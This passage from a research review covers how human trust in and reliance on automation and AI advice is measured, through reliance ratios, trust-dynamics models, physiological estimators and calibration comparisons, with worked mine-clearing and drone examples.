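An engineer who digs at every alarm but also probes ground where the robot gave no alarm probably thinks it misses mines. A colleague who ignores half of its alarms probably thinks it gives too many false ones. The two could agree with the robot equally often overall, even though a more sensitive detector would reassure the first and annoy the second.

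The meanings of these terms also vary between studies. Ranes and colleagues use "compliance" to mean turning automation on after a prompt, and "reliance" to mean how long it stays on. Anyone comparing results across studies has to check what the researchers measured.

### Switching to good advice and resisting bad advice

Agreement is harder to interpret when the machine only gives advice. Suppose the engineer decides whether each of 100 radar images shows a mine, then sees the robot's classifications and makes her final decisions. If those match the robot's on 91 images, the figure may overstate how much she relies on it, because her initial decisions may already have matched on 70.

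Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by recording one decision before the advice and one after it. They leave out the cases in which the person and the machine agreed from the start and calculate two ratios from the rest:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases in which the person was first wrong and the machine was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the machine's answer.
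- *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases in which the person was first right and the machine was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept their own answer.

The engineer and the robot disagreed on 30 images. On 20 of these, she was wrong and the robot was right, and she switched to its answer on 15, so her relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 0.75. On the other 10, she was right and the robot was wrong, and she kept her answer on 4, so her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. Switching corrected 15 of her answers and made 6 wrong, for a net gain of 9 right answers.

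She followed the robot in 21 of the 30 disagreements, or 70%. Two colleagues who also followed it in 21 could have done much better or much worse:

| | Switched to a right answer | Gave up a right answer | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 15 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 9 |
| Discerning colleague | 20 of 20 | 1 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 19 |
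| Gullible colleague | 11 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 1 |

The engineer did better with the robot than without it, but slightly worse than the robot would have done alone. If she had always followed it, she would have gained 20 right answers and lost 10, a net gain of 10. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only when the person and machine together outperform either one alone. Only the discerning colleague meets that standard.

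Measuring the ratios precisely takes a lot of data. The engineer's relative self-reliance of 40% has a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 74%, and a good machine seldom makes the errors needed to measure it. Researchers can collect more data by showing people more errors than the machine normally makes. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a model that was normally 86% accurate. They chose the reviews so that the model was right only half the time.

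In that experiment, people who saw only the model's verdict switched to right advice in 30% of the relevant cases and resisted wrong advice in 72%. When the display also highlighted the words that had influenced the model, the figures were 39% and 69%. The rise in switching was barely statistically significant, and the fall in resistance was not significant. This suggests that the highlighting helped people accept good advice without making them much more likely to accept wrong advice. But the participants were right only about 55% of the time on their own, so some of the right answers they kept were lucky guesses.

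Other explanations have worked less well. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only pointed out important features. They also lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation, so people abandoned more of their own correct answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations increased appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points overall. But people rejected wrong advice 40% of the time without explanations and 38% with them, so the improvement doesn't show that they got better at spotting errors.

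### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

The engineer might follow the robot too often, or she might follow it about as often as she should but on the wrong images. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these faults by comparing a real person with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information.

They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the machine's answer when it differs from the person's own. The engineer's is 70%. Suppose that the images contain enough information to settle all 30 disagreements. The calculation then goes as follows:

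1. Always following the robot would give 20 right answers and always ignoring it would give 10. The better score, 20, is the baseline.
2. An ideal decision-maker would get all 30 right by following the robot in exactly 20 cases, a reliance level of 67%.
3. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the robot in 21 cases, as the engineer did, would get 29 right.
4. The engineer got 19 right.

She lost only one answer by relying on the robot slightly too often (30 − 29) and the other ten by failing to tell its good advice from its bad (29 − 19). Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the ideal score and the baseline, which is also 10 here. This gives a *reliance loss* of 0.1 and a *discrimination loss* of 1.0.

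Telling the engineer to trust the robot less would therefore help very little. She needs help to see which of its verdicts to doubt, such as a warning when the ground is wet clay. Someone who ignored the robot completely would have the opposite problem, with a reliance loss of 2.0 and no discrimination loss. Discrimination loss is the closest behavioural equivalent of poor resolution, since it arises when people's reliance doesn't follow real differences in the machine's performance.

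In practice, some wrong verdicts look exactly like right ones, so nobody could get all 30 right. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate the ideal score in two ways, first assuming that every case can be told apart and then grouping similar cases together. Their method can also weight errors differently, so that a missed mine counts more than a false alarm.

In a well-known experiment, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school admission test with the help of an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explaining the AI's answers didn't improve the results, and the researchers suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI more than was ideal, but that this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers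 to accept.

All of these calculations need the person's own first answer, and asking for it changes the situation. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Schemmer and colleagues accept that answering first may explain why their participants switched so rarely. Researchers could instead estimate the first answers from those of other people who worked on the same cases alone, although this too is only an approximation.

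### How closely does behaviour follow trust?

Patton collected published correlations between people's stated trust in a machine and how much they depended on it, whether by switching it on, acting on its alarms or taking the absence of an alarm to mean that nothing was wrong. The weighted average correlation was 0.15, so stated trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour between people. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) also found a low average. In experiments that varied a machine's reliability, they found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A tester who watched only behaviour after an upgrade could therefore underestimate how much trust ratings had risen.

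The correlations behind the average of 0.15 range from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest comes from an experiment with six people, too few to rule out a true correlation of zero. Patton's average also combines responses to alarms with responses to silence, which can make a link look weaker than it is when their correlations with trust have opposite signs. In two samples that Patton lists, of 58 and 98 people, trust correlated slightly negatively with acting on alarms (−0.03 to −0.22) and slightly positively with accepting silence (0.13 to 0.20).

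Measurement error weakens correlations too, but it can't explain most of the gap. If the questionnaire and the behavioural record each had a reliability of 0.7, an observed correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.21, which is still small.

More importantly, these correlations compare different people. A trusting person may use a machine no more than a sceptical colleague does, yet both may use it less after it fails. In the plant experiments that Lee and See reviewed, which followed operators as faults came and went, trust helped to predict reliance much better. Behaviour may therefore be a better guide to changes in one person's trust than to differences in trust between people.

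The result also depends on what the questionnaire measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between following an AI's advice and how much people said they relied on it. Stated reliance is narrower than trust and closer to the behaviour, which may be why the correlation was stronger. Even so, stated reliance left more than 80% of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

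Ranes and colleagues had 17 US Army aviators each handle four simulated flying tasks at once, any of which they could hand over to automation. Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust technology nor their scores on the Jian scale predicted how much they used the automation. They also used it about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable, but the five-minute trials may have been too short for them to notice the difference. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a weak link between trust and use.

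Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural sign of trust, because people who trusted automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. That average is uncertain because it comes from only three correlations, two from a single study of 35 people and one from a study of six.

### Self-confidence and workload

One reason for the gap is that people compare the machine with themselves, as the operators in Lee and Moray's plant experiments did. Trust minus self-confidence should therefore predict reliance better than trust alone. If the engineer rates her trust in the robot at 5 out of 7 and her own skill at 6, she will tend to clear the lane by hand. After a sleepless night she may rate her skill at 3 and send the robot, although her trust in it is still 5.

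Patton's own experiments support this account. People used automation more when their trust in it was high and their self-confidence was low, both in a simulated warehouse and in a task of detecting hostile ships. Patton also cites a 1995 study in which self-confidence influenced the use of automation but did not accurately reflect how good people were at the task. People who first do a task by hand feel more confident in themselves than people who start with the automation, so two crews could use the same robot at different rates merely because their training followed a different order.

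Workload also influences how much people depend on automation. According to Patton's review, they usually depend on it more as their work gets harder, though a few studies have found the opposite. In Patton's warehouse experiment, extra difficulty changed neither how much people used the automation nor their self-confidence. In a later version of the ship-detection task, use of the automation depended on how heavy the workload felt. The Army aviators were also more likely to accept a prompt to turn on automation when they felt busy. Their workload ratings averaged about 30% higher when they accepted a prompt than when they did not.

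Workload also makes monitoring harder to interpret as a sign of trust. In one experiment in Patton's review, people looked at the automated task less as they got busier, although their stated trust stayed the same. In another, they looked at it less and also trusted it less. Less looking did not mean more trust in either experiment.

Testers who want to infer trust from behaviour should also record the operator's workload and self-confidence, and the stakes of the task, which determine how much the operator must trust the system before delegating to it.

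### Following a faulty robot

A staged fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology provides striking evidence that people will follow an unreliable machine. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues first had a robot guide each participant to a room, which it did badly for half of them. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke. Participants could follow the robot's directions or leave the way they had come in. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had just seen it make mistakes. In a further small experiment, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

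Robinette and colleagues called this overtrust, with fairly good reason. Unlike the driver lost at night, the participants already knew another way out. But haste and smoke may have kept some of them from thinking of it. Others may have assumed that the building's managers had put the robot there for emergencies, or guessed that the fire was not real. Each of these would have produced the same behaviour even if the participants had little trust in the robot itself.

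Because everyone followed the robot, their choice can't be used to tell who trusted it. Even if its earlier mistakes had lowered trust in half of the group, the record of who followed would look the same. The distinction hardly matters for fire safety, because designers have to plan for people who follow a faulty robot whatever their reasons.

### Usage logs of software agents

Software companies can observe reliance on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, many of them with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default the agent asks for permission before each action, but users can let it act without approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did this in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750.

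Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic's explanation is that people changed how they supervised the agent. Users who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, but once they let the agent run, they have to step in when it goes wrong. This explains the data better than treating delegation as trust and takeovers as distrust, which would mean that experience made people both more and less trusting.

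The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so the growth reflects a small number of ambitious jobs rather than typical use.

Anthropic suggests that the gradual rise in automatic approval reflects a "steady accumulation of trust". That is possible, but the logs fit other explanations too:

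- New users may not yet have changed the default setting, as Anthropic acknowledges.
- People who disliked the agent may have given up long before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting ones in the data.
- Programmers can run code to see whether it works, so they can check the result instead of each step.
- Mistakes may be cheap. Among actions by agents that outside developers had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

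The same data on outside developers' agents show how practical limits affect supervision. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. People have no obvious reason to trust an agent more with harder work, but approving every step of a long job is tedious. These figures are rough, because Anthropic used its own AI model to classify the actions, and the model sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

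Logs can show how reliance changes over months of real work, which few experiments can do, but they show much less about whether people are paying attention. The Resilient Cyber newsletter article *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of agents' permission requests. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote in August 2026 that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them act safely.

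The 93% figure doesn't show whether users read what they approve. If 7% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 93% of all requests. So will someone who refuses 7% at random, but that person will let through 93% of the harmful ones. To tell the two apart, a company could mix in test requests that a careful user ought to refuse but that do no harm if approved. The share of test requests that users refused would be much like relative self-reliance, because it would measure how often people go against the machine when it is wrong.

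## Estimating trust during a mission from models and body signals

The engineer's trust in the mine-clearing robot may rise and fall several times in an hour. Asking her about it interrupts her work, and her behaviour depends on more than trust. Some researchers therefore try to estimate trust continuously, either by calculating it from the robot's successes and failures or by inferring it from signals such as the operator's heartbeat. A good estimate would show when her trust changed and what happened just before, and it could eventually let a robot adapt to the person using it.

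### Trust as a running tally

Researchers have modeled changes in trust for decades, but *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana et al., 2023) notes that most of the models are conceptual and include components that are hard to measure. The model in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) needs only the machine's record and occasional ratings. Guo and Yang designed it to reproduce three findings from earlier experiments: a person's trust at any moment depends on their trust just before, failures usually change trust more than successes do, and trust stabilizes as people gain experience with the same machine.

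The model describes trust after each task by a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. In effect, α is a tally of good experiences and β a tally of bad ones. The predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

trust = α / (α + β).

Each success adds a weight u to α, and each failure adds a weight v to β. Suppose that the engineer starts with both tallies at 2, and that a failure counts three times as much as a success (u = 1 and v = 3):

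| Event | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| First success | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Eighth success | 10 | 2 | 0.83 |
| One failure | 10 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Fifteen more successes | 25 | 5 | 0.83 |

After the failure, her predicted trust is 0.67, although the robot has succeeded in eight of nine tasks (89%). The robot then needs 15 successes in a row to return her predicted trust to its level before the failure.

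The starting values represent her trust before the job begins, and larger values make that trust change more slowly. If both were 20 instead of 2, she would still start at 0.50, but eight successes would raise her trust only to 0.58. Experience has the same effect. A failure on her first task would cut her trust from 0.50 to 0.29, while a failure after 80 straight successes would cut it only from 0.98 to 0.94.

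Over many tasks the starting values stop mattering. If the robot succeeds with probability r, trust approaches

ru / (ru + (1 − r)v).

With r = 8/9 and the same weights, the limit is 8/11, or 0.73. Only someone who weighted successes and failures equally would end up at 0.89, the machine's success rate. According to the model, the trust of a person who weights failures more heavily stays below that rate however long they work with the machine. This is not necessarily a mistake, because a trust rating need not be an estimate of the success rate.

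The formula also ignores the order of events. One failure followed by eight successes gives 0.67 too, so an error from an hour ago counts as much as one from a moment ago. Most people's trust probably doesn't work this way.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' warnings of possible threats. The warnings were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, Guo and Yang used the other 38 people's data to estimate typical weights and starting values, then adjusted these to fit the person's first ten ratings and one rating in every ten after that. The predictions had a root mean square error (a kind of average that gives extra weight to large misses) of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139. The comparison was somewhat unfair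 to the less accurate one, Optimo, because it normally also uses the operator's behaviour, which Guo and Yang left out so that all three models had the same information.

The model reduces the need to ask people about their trust but doesn't eliminate it. Its error was 0.059 with a rating every two trials and 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Most participants' trust also levelled off, so repeating each person's last rating might have worked fairly well. A tougher test would also compare the model with that rule.

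Some people did not behave as the model assumes. Guo and Yang describe "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and a few "disbelievers", who reported very low trust almost throughout.

A bigger obstacle in the field is that the model assumes people learn at once whether each task succeeded, but the engineer may not find out for days that the robot missed a mine. If testers fed their own record of the robot's errors into the model, it would predict a drop in trust that hadn't happened. It would then fail to identify the operators who worry testers most, those who still trust the robot because they haven't noticed its mistakes.

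### Models in which trust lags behind performance

Other models let old events fade. In their simplest form,

next trust = a × present trust + b × recent performance + c.

If a is slightly below 1, trust moves slowly and lags behind performance, but the effect of any one event gradually disappears.

*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) uses this form with different values of a, b and c for good and bad performance. A person in the model can therefore lose trust quickly and regain it slowly, or the reverse. The model measures performance against expectations by comparing the machine's recent success rate with its longer-run rate.

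Fifty-one participants supervised simulated robots that were searching for 30 survivors. They chose how widely the robots spread out, and did subtractions as a side task. Trust reports were event-based. Participants pressed a control when their trust rose or fell, rather than giving a full rating at fixed times, and each press changed their reported trust by five percentage points. The simulation paused only if they had reported nothing for 45 seconds. This method takes less effort than repeated ratings, but a lack of reports could mean either that trust was steady or that the operator was busy.

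Williams and colleagues fitted their models to each person's first session and tested them on the second. They found three groups. About 59% of people were "ambivalent", gaining and losing trust at similar speeds. About 33% were pessimistic, quick to lose trust and slow to regain it, and 8% were optimistic. Models fitted to individuals had smaller worst-case errors than a single model for everyone. The models for the pessimistic and optimistic groups did even better. Williams and colleagues attribute this to the individual models fitting the first session too closely, since people responded differently in the second.

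If group models are better, a new operator would need to answer only enough questions to identify her group, but the evidence that they are better is weak. The comparison uses the largest error in each group, and the largest error among about four optimists will tend to be smaller than the largest among 51 people. In the fitted model for pessimists, good performance also slightly lowers trust, which suggests that something other than performance was driving their reports.

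In *Human Autonomy Teaming*, Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues propose a stronger kind of lag based on hysteresis, the delay with which some materials respond to a force. In their model, the longer trust has stayed high or low, the harder it is to shift. This would help explain why trust recovered so slowly after faults in the plant experiments. However, trust in this model rises only as far as the machine deserves, so the model cannot represent overtrust like that of the Patriot crews.

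A model that calculates trust from performance also can't detect changes in trust that have other causes, such as a sergeant's warning about the robot. Signals from the operator's body might reveal those changes.

### What the sensors record

| Sensor | What it records | What researchers often infer | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes on the chest | Timing of heartbeats | Stress or effort | Movement, heat |
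| Electrodes on the fingers | How well the skin conducts electricity, which rises with sweat | Emotional arousal | Movement, heat |
| Eye tracker | Direction of gaze, blinks and pupil size | Attention | Brightness, layout of the display |
| Electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) | Voltage changes from brain activity, within milliseconds | Attention, or surprise at an error | Blinks, tense muscles |
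| Near-infrared light on the scalp | Oxygen in the blood near the brain's surface, over several seconds | Mental effort | Head movement |

None of these sensors measures trust directly. The review *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* reports that lower skin conductance goes with higher trust, presumably because people who trust a machine are calmer and have less to think about. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) reports that earlier studies linked trust in automated agents to rhythmic brain activity at the front of the head, and trust between people to changes in the pupils.

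Gaze has the clearest connection to trust, as Patton's findings on monitoring suggested. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the less people trusted an automated parking system, the more time they spent watching it. In another experiment, which used a self-driving golf cart, heart measures, behaviour and stated trust hardly agreed.

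Stites and colleagues looked for a marker of trust in the brain. Participants watched a simulated algorithm respond to letters on a screen, correctly either 60% or 90% of the time. About half a second after an error, a wave of brain activity was larger when the algorithm was 90% accurate. The researchers compare this wave to a well-known response to rare events, so it probably reflects surprise. It was related to stated trust in only one condition, where people with a smaller response trusted the algorithm more. In an earlier experiment of the same kind, people with higher trust had a larger response to errors, though in a different part of the brain signal. Researchers therefore can't determine how much a person trusts a machine from the size of such a wave. The participants also had nothing at stake and made no decisions, so it is doubtful that they needed to trust the algorithm at all.

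### The University of Colorado study

A combination of signals might be enough even if no single signal is. A University of Colorado study, *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (2025), used all five kinds of sensor in the table and a belt that recorded breathing.

Seven men and five women worked with a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite data. Every 30 seconds the system classified data from two satellites. Participants could accept the result, or open it to look at images and other data and then agree or disagree. They also picked places on a map for the satellites to photograph, so checking the system left less time for the map. Their pay included a performance bonus.

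Each participant came in on four days and used a different version of the system each time. The system was right 67% or 84% of the time, and its explanations were in either terse or natural language. Each session had six trials of six minutes. Every 45 seconds the task paused and participants moved a slider to show how much they agreed with the statement "I trust this autonomous system". The 12 participants gave 2,304 ratings in all.

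The researchers calculated 680 features from sensor data, participants' clicks and background questionnaires. These included the average power of one brain rhythm and the share of results a person reviewed. The researchers adjusted many features for each person's resting level. They used a statistical procedure to select the most useful features and a linear regression to combine them into a predicted rating.

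To test the model, the researchers set aside one random trial from every session, built the model on the rest, and repeated this ten times. The measure of accuracy was

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average rating).

The Colorado model scored 0.64 on the trials set aside for testing, where 1 means predicting every rating exactly and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average. Its typical error was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures imply that always guessing the average would have given an error of about 0.22.

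This is a real improvement, but the sensors may have contributed less to it than it seems. Some participants gave consistently high or low ratings. In a group of 12, background details such as age and attitude to automation come close to identifying each person, so the model could have learned much about their usual ratings. Comparing its accuracy with that of simply guessing each person's average would show how well it follows changes from moment to moment. It was also less accurate for people whose trust swung sharply. Because the model used clicks as well as sensor data, its score does not show how much the sensors added.

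The model was large for the amount of data, with an average of about 320 predictors, or one for every six ratings used to build it. It explained 83% of the variation in those ratings but noticeably less in new trials.

Each test trial came from a person whose other trials had been used to build the model. When the researchers left out all of one person's data, predictions for that person were worse, but they do not report by how much. An army using such a model would therefore need to collect sensor data and ratings from each operator first.

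### Predicting the trust of new people

Another study from the same laboratory, *Operator-agnostic and real-time usable psychophysiological models of trust, workload, and situation awareness* (2025), did report results for new people. Ten participants helped a simulated autonomous system run a spacecraft's life support. They wore four kinds of sensor, none of them on the scalp, and filled in questionnaires after each of 15 short trials. The model used no background information and only features that a computer could calculate during a mission. Its Q² for people left out of the fitting was 0.58 for trust, 0.46 for mental workload and 0.74 for situation awareness.

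This result is encouraging but early, since the study had only ten people. It may also be too optimistic, because the study used internal validation. According to the satellite study, researchers who use this method often choose their features using the whole dataset, including the data they later test the model on.

Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026), in *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, estimated trust from brain signals alone. Ten people did the satellite task wearing 62 electrodes, and the model's predictions for held-out trials correlated at 0.60 with their ratings. Most of the gain in accuracy came with the assumption that trust carries over from one moment to the next. A simple model that treated each moment separately had an error of 0.170, and a model with this assumption had an error of 0.128. The full model, which processed the brain signals in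 a more elaborate way, reached 0.123, but this further improvement was not statistically significant. The predictions also used brain activity from later in the same trial, which would not be available during a live mission.

*Using Physiological Measures, Gaze, and Facial Expressions to Model Human Trust* (Green and Iqbal, 2025) reports a much higher accuracy, 97.5%. Thirty people did word searches while a robot assembled toy sandwiches. For half of the participants, the robot got the last two of its four sandwiches wrong. Participants rated their trust once after each four-minute task. The researchers cut each recording into 30-second windows that started ten seconds apart, and gave every window the rating for its task. The accuracy should be interpreted cautiously because the roughly 2,600 windows share only 120 ratings.

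Neighbouring windows share two-thirds of their data. If some are used to train a model and others to test it, the model can score well by recognising a particular person on a particular task, regardless of how much that person trusts the robot. The 97.5% result is evidence about trust only to the extent that the test kept such windows apart. The labels are also doubtful, because the robot made its mistake near the end of the sandwich. For the first failed sandwich, most of the windows labelled with the later rating came from before the mistake.

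### Estimators learn the flaws of the ratings

All the estimators tested in these studies learned from people's own reports of their trust. *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* observes that quantitative models of trust tend to start from such ratings or from choices to trust or distrust. An estimator trained on ratings can at best predict the rating a person would have given. If people rate their trust 0.1 too high to please the experimenter, the estimator will learn to add 0.1. If some of them are rating the robot's manufacturer instead of the robot, its estimates will partly reflect trust in the manufacturer.

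Random errors matter less over thousands of ratings, and a good estimator could even be less noisy than a single rating. But the errors still limit the estimator's score. If a fifth of the variation in ratings is noise, a model that estimated everyone's trust perfectly would still have a Q² of only 0.8.

The Colorado researchers found that their slider ratings agreed well with the Jian scale, a questionnaire, but both are self-reports, so the agreement does not independently validate the ratings. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that slider ratings "are not an objective ground truth" and recommend adding records of reliance and intervention.

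Researchers can also ask people to choose between two robot movements instead of rating their trust. Choosing is easier than rating and avoids the problem that people use scales differently. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026), people working beside a robot on a chemical task chose the movement they preferred from each pair. A model predicted their choices from their body language with 84% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. But a preference may not reflect trust, since someone might prefer a slow robot that keeps its distance because it is more comfortable to work with.

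### Stress and workload can look like distrust

A failing robot gives the engineer more work and may frighten her. Her heart rate rises as her trust falls, so a model can learn to predict low trust from a fast heartbeat. Its predictions will be accurate in the laboratory as long as the two occur together. If her unit then comes under fire while the robot is working perfectly, her heart rate will rise and the model will wrongly predict low trust.

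Researchers already use the same signals to measure other states. *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications* (Singh, Chanel and Roy, 2021) uses brain activity, heartbeats and eye movements to estimate workload in pilots teamed with drones.

A change in heart rate needs interpretation before it can be used to estimate trust. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), researchers told some people that an automated car was high-risk and others that it was low-risk. Heart rates rose when the car made errors. When a support vehicle then approached, they fell in the low-risk group and rose in the high-risk group. The researchers interpreted the first rise as a momentary breach of trust, but it could equally have been alarm or irritation at being stuck.

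Measuring several states at once helps researchers tell them apart. The researchers in the spacecraft study asked about workload separately from trust, so they can check whether their trust estimate is actually measuring workload.

### What independent validation would take

A convincing test of an estimator would include the following:

1. Researchers leave out whole people, and preferably whole tasks, before they choose any features.
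2. They compare the estimator with simple rules, such as repeating the person's last rating or average rating, or using the machine's recent success rate.
3. They vary workload while the machine's reliability stays the same, and reliability while workload stays the same. The estimate should follow trust in both cases.
4. They check the estimate against something other than a rating, such as whether the engineer rechecks a lane when she has time to do so and a missed mine would cost her money.

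The third test is hard because changing a machine's reliability usually changes the workload too. Researchers could instead try to change trust by describing the same machine differently, but they would have to confirm that the descriptions changed trust. Stites and colleagues found that telling people about an algorithm's weakness changed neither their brain responses nor their trust ratings. The fourth test has no perfect standard either, because behaviour is only loosely related to trust. Still, agreement between ratings, behaviour and body signals would be much better evidence than a good prediction of ratings alone.

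Until an estimator passes such tests, its reasonable uses are modest. After an exercise, testers could use it to find moments when something seems to have changed, replay them, and ask the engineer what she was thinking. During a long task, it could help testers choose when to question her, so that she answers five times instead of fifty. Brain responses to errors may help show which mistakes people notice, a narrower question than whether they trust the machine.

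A typical error of 0.13 matters more when judging individuals, because an operator whose own rating would be 0.60 could easily receive an estimate of 0.47 or 0.73. The spacecraft study also reports that construction workers were reluctant to wear sensors at work because they worried about sharing personal data with managers. Soldiers whose careers depended on the readings would have at least as much reason to object. Comfort is also a problem, and according to the satellite study, nobody could realistically wear all six kinds of sensor on a mission.

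## Comparing trust with trustworthiness and correcting the gap

Testers who have measured an operator's trust and a system's performance still have to compare the two. They can't meaningfully convert a questionnaire score to a percentage and subtract it from a success rate, because someone who circles 5 on a 7-point scale is not estimating how often the system succeeds. Suppose that an operator's answers average 5.2 out of 7 and that the system succeeds 93% of the time. Dividing 5.2 by 7 gives 74%, which would put trust 19 percentage points below performance. But the scale starts at 1, so 5.2 lies 70% of the way along it, which would make the gap 23 points.

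Questionnaire answers also reflect things other than the expected success rate, such as whether the operator likes the manufacturer and how serious a failure would be. Of two operators who both expect 93 successes in 100, one might circle 5 and the other 6. Researchers can still use the questionnaire to check whether trust falls when the system gets worse, but not to tell whether a score of 5.2 is too high.

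### Estimates and calibration points

One solution is to ask people to estimate the success rate itself: "Out of 100 night missions, how many will the system complete?" This fits the review *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, which treats calibration as the difference between how trustworthy a person believes a system to be and how trustworthy it is. The question must specify the same task, conditions and standard of success as the tests. Testers must also allow for uncertainty in their results. In wet clay, for example, the mine-clearing robot's true success rate could be anywhere from 80% to 98%, so an engineer who estimates 85% isn't clearly wrong.

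Another solution is to look at the operator's choices. In 2019 Patricia McDermott and Ronna ten Brink, of the nonprofit research organisation MITRE, proposed observing operators at *calibration points*, moments in a task when testers already know whether relying on the system is right or wrong. Suppose trials have shown that the robot finds nearly every mine in dry sand but misses a third of them in waterlogged ground. Testers could send the engineer to ten lanes of each kind and record where she uses the robot. If she uses it everywhere, she is right at all ten dry lanes and wrong at all ten wet ones. Testers should report the two results separately, because someone who never used the robot would also score 50% overall.

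At a calibration point, testers judge the choice to rely on the robot by its odds of success. The reliance ratios that researchers use for AI advice instead sort cases afterwards by whether the machine was right. Sending the robot down a waterlogged lane is a mistake even if it gets through without missing anything. With the stakes used earlier, relying on the robot is right only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. Nobody yet knows whether it does on wet clay, so wet clay would make a poor calibration point.

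### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe trust in terms of calibration (the match between trust and what the system can do), resolution (how far trust varies with real differences in capability), and *specificity* (how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular time). With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function according to what that function can do. With high temporal specificity, trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment.

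If operators give their trust as an estimated probability, testers can put numbers on calibration and resolution. For each condition, let w be its share of all missions, s the system's success rate and t the operator's estimate of that rate. Then

average gap = sum of w(t − s)

average size of the gap = sum of w|t − s|.

Overtrust and undertrust cancel out in the first formula but add up in the second. A simple measure of resolution is the change in t between two conditions divided by the change in s. It is 1 if the estimate changes as much as the success rate, 0 if the estimate doesn't change, and more than 1 if the operator overreacts.

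### A system that works better by day

Suppose an operator uses a drone to search for vehicles, and the drone's software can do the search alone. Half the missions take place by day and half at night.

| | Day | Night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's success rate | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.825 |
| Operator's success rate without the system | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Operator's estimate of the system | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
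| Gap (estimate minus success rate) | −0.12 | +0.13 | +0.005 |

She undertrusts the system by day and overtrusts it at night. These errors nearly cancel, so the average gap is half a percentage point, and a tester who looked only at that would call her trust almost perfectly calibrated. The average size of the gap, regardless of direction, is 12.5 percentage points, and her resolution is zero.

Because 0.83 is higher than her own success rate, she always uses the system and succeeds in 82.5% of missions. If she used it only by day and did the night searches herself, she would succeed in (0.95 + 0.80)/2, or 87.5%, of missions, which is 50 more successes per thousand.

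All of the loss comes from the night missions. By day she underestimates the system by 12 points but uses it anyway, so the error does no harm. An error in an estimate matters only if it changes what the operator does, which means that a smaller gap doesn't always lead to better decisions:

| | Estimate by day | Estimate at night | Average size of gap | Uses the system | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
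| Original operator | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.125 | Always | 82.5% |
| Second operator | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.055 | Always | 82.5% |
| Third operator | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.115 | By day | 87.5% |

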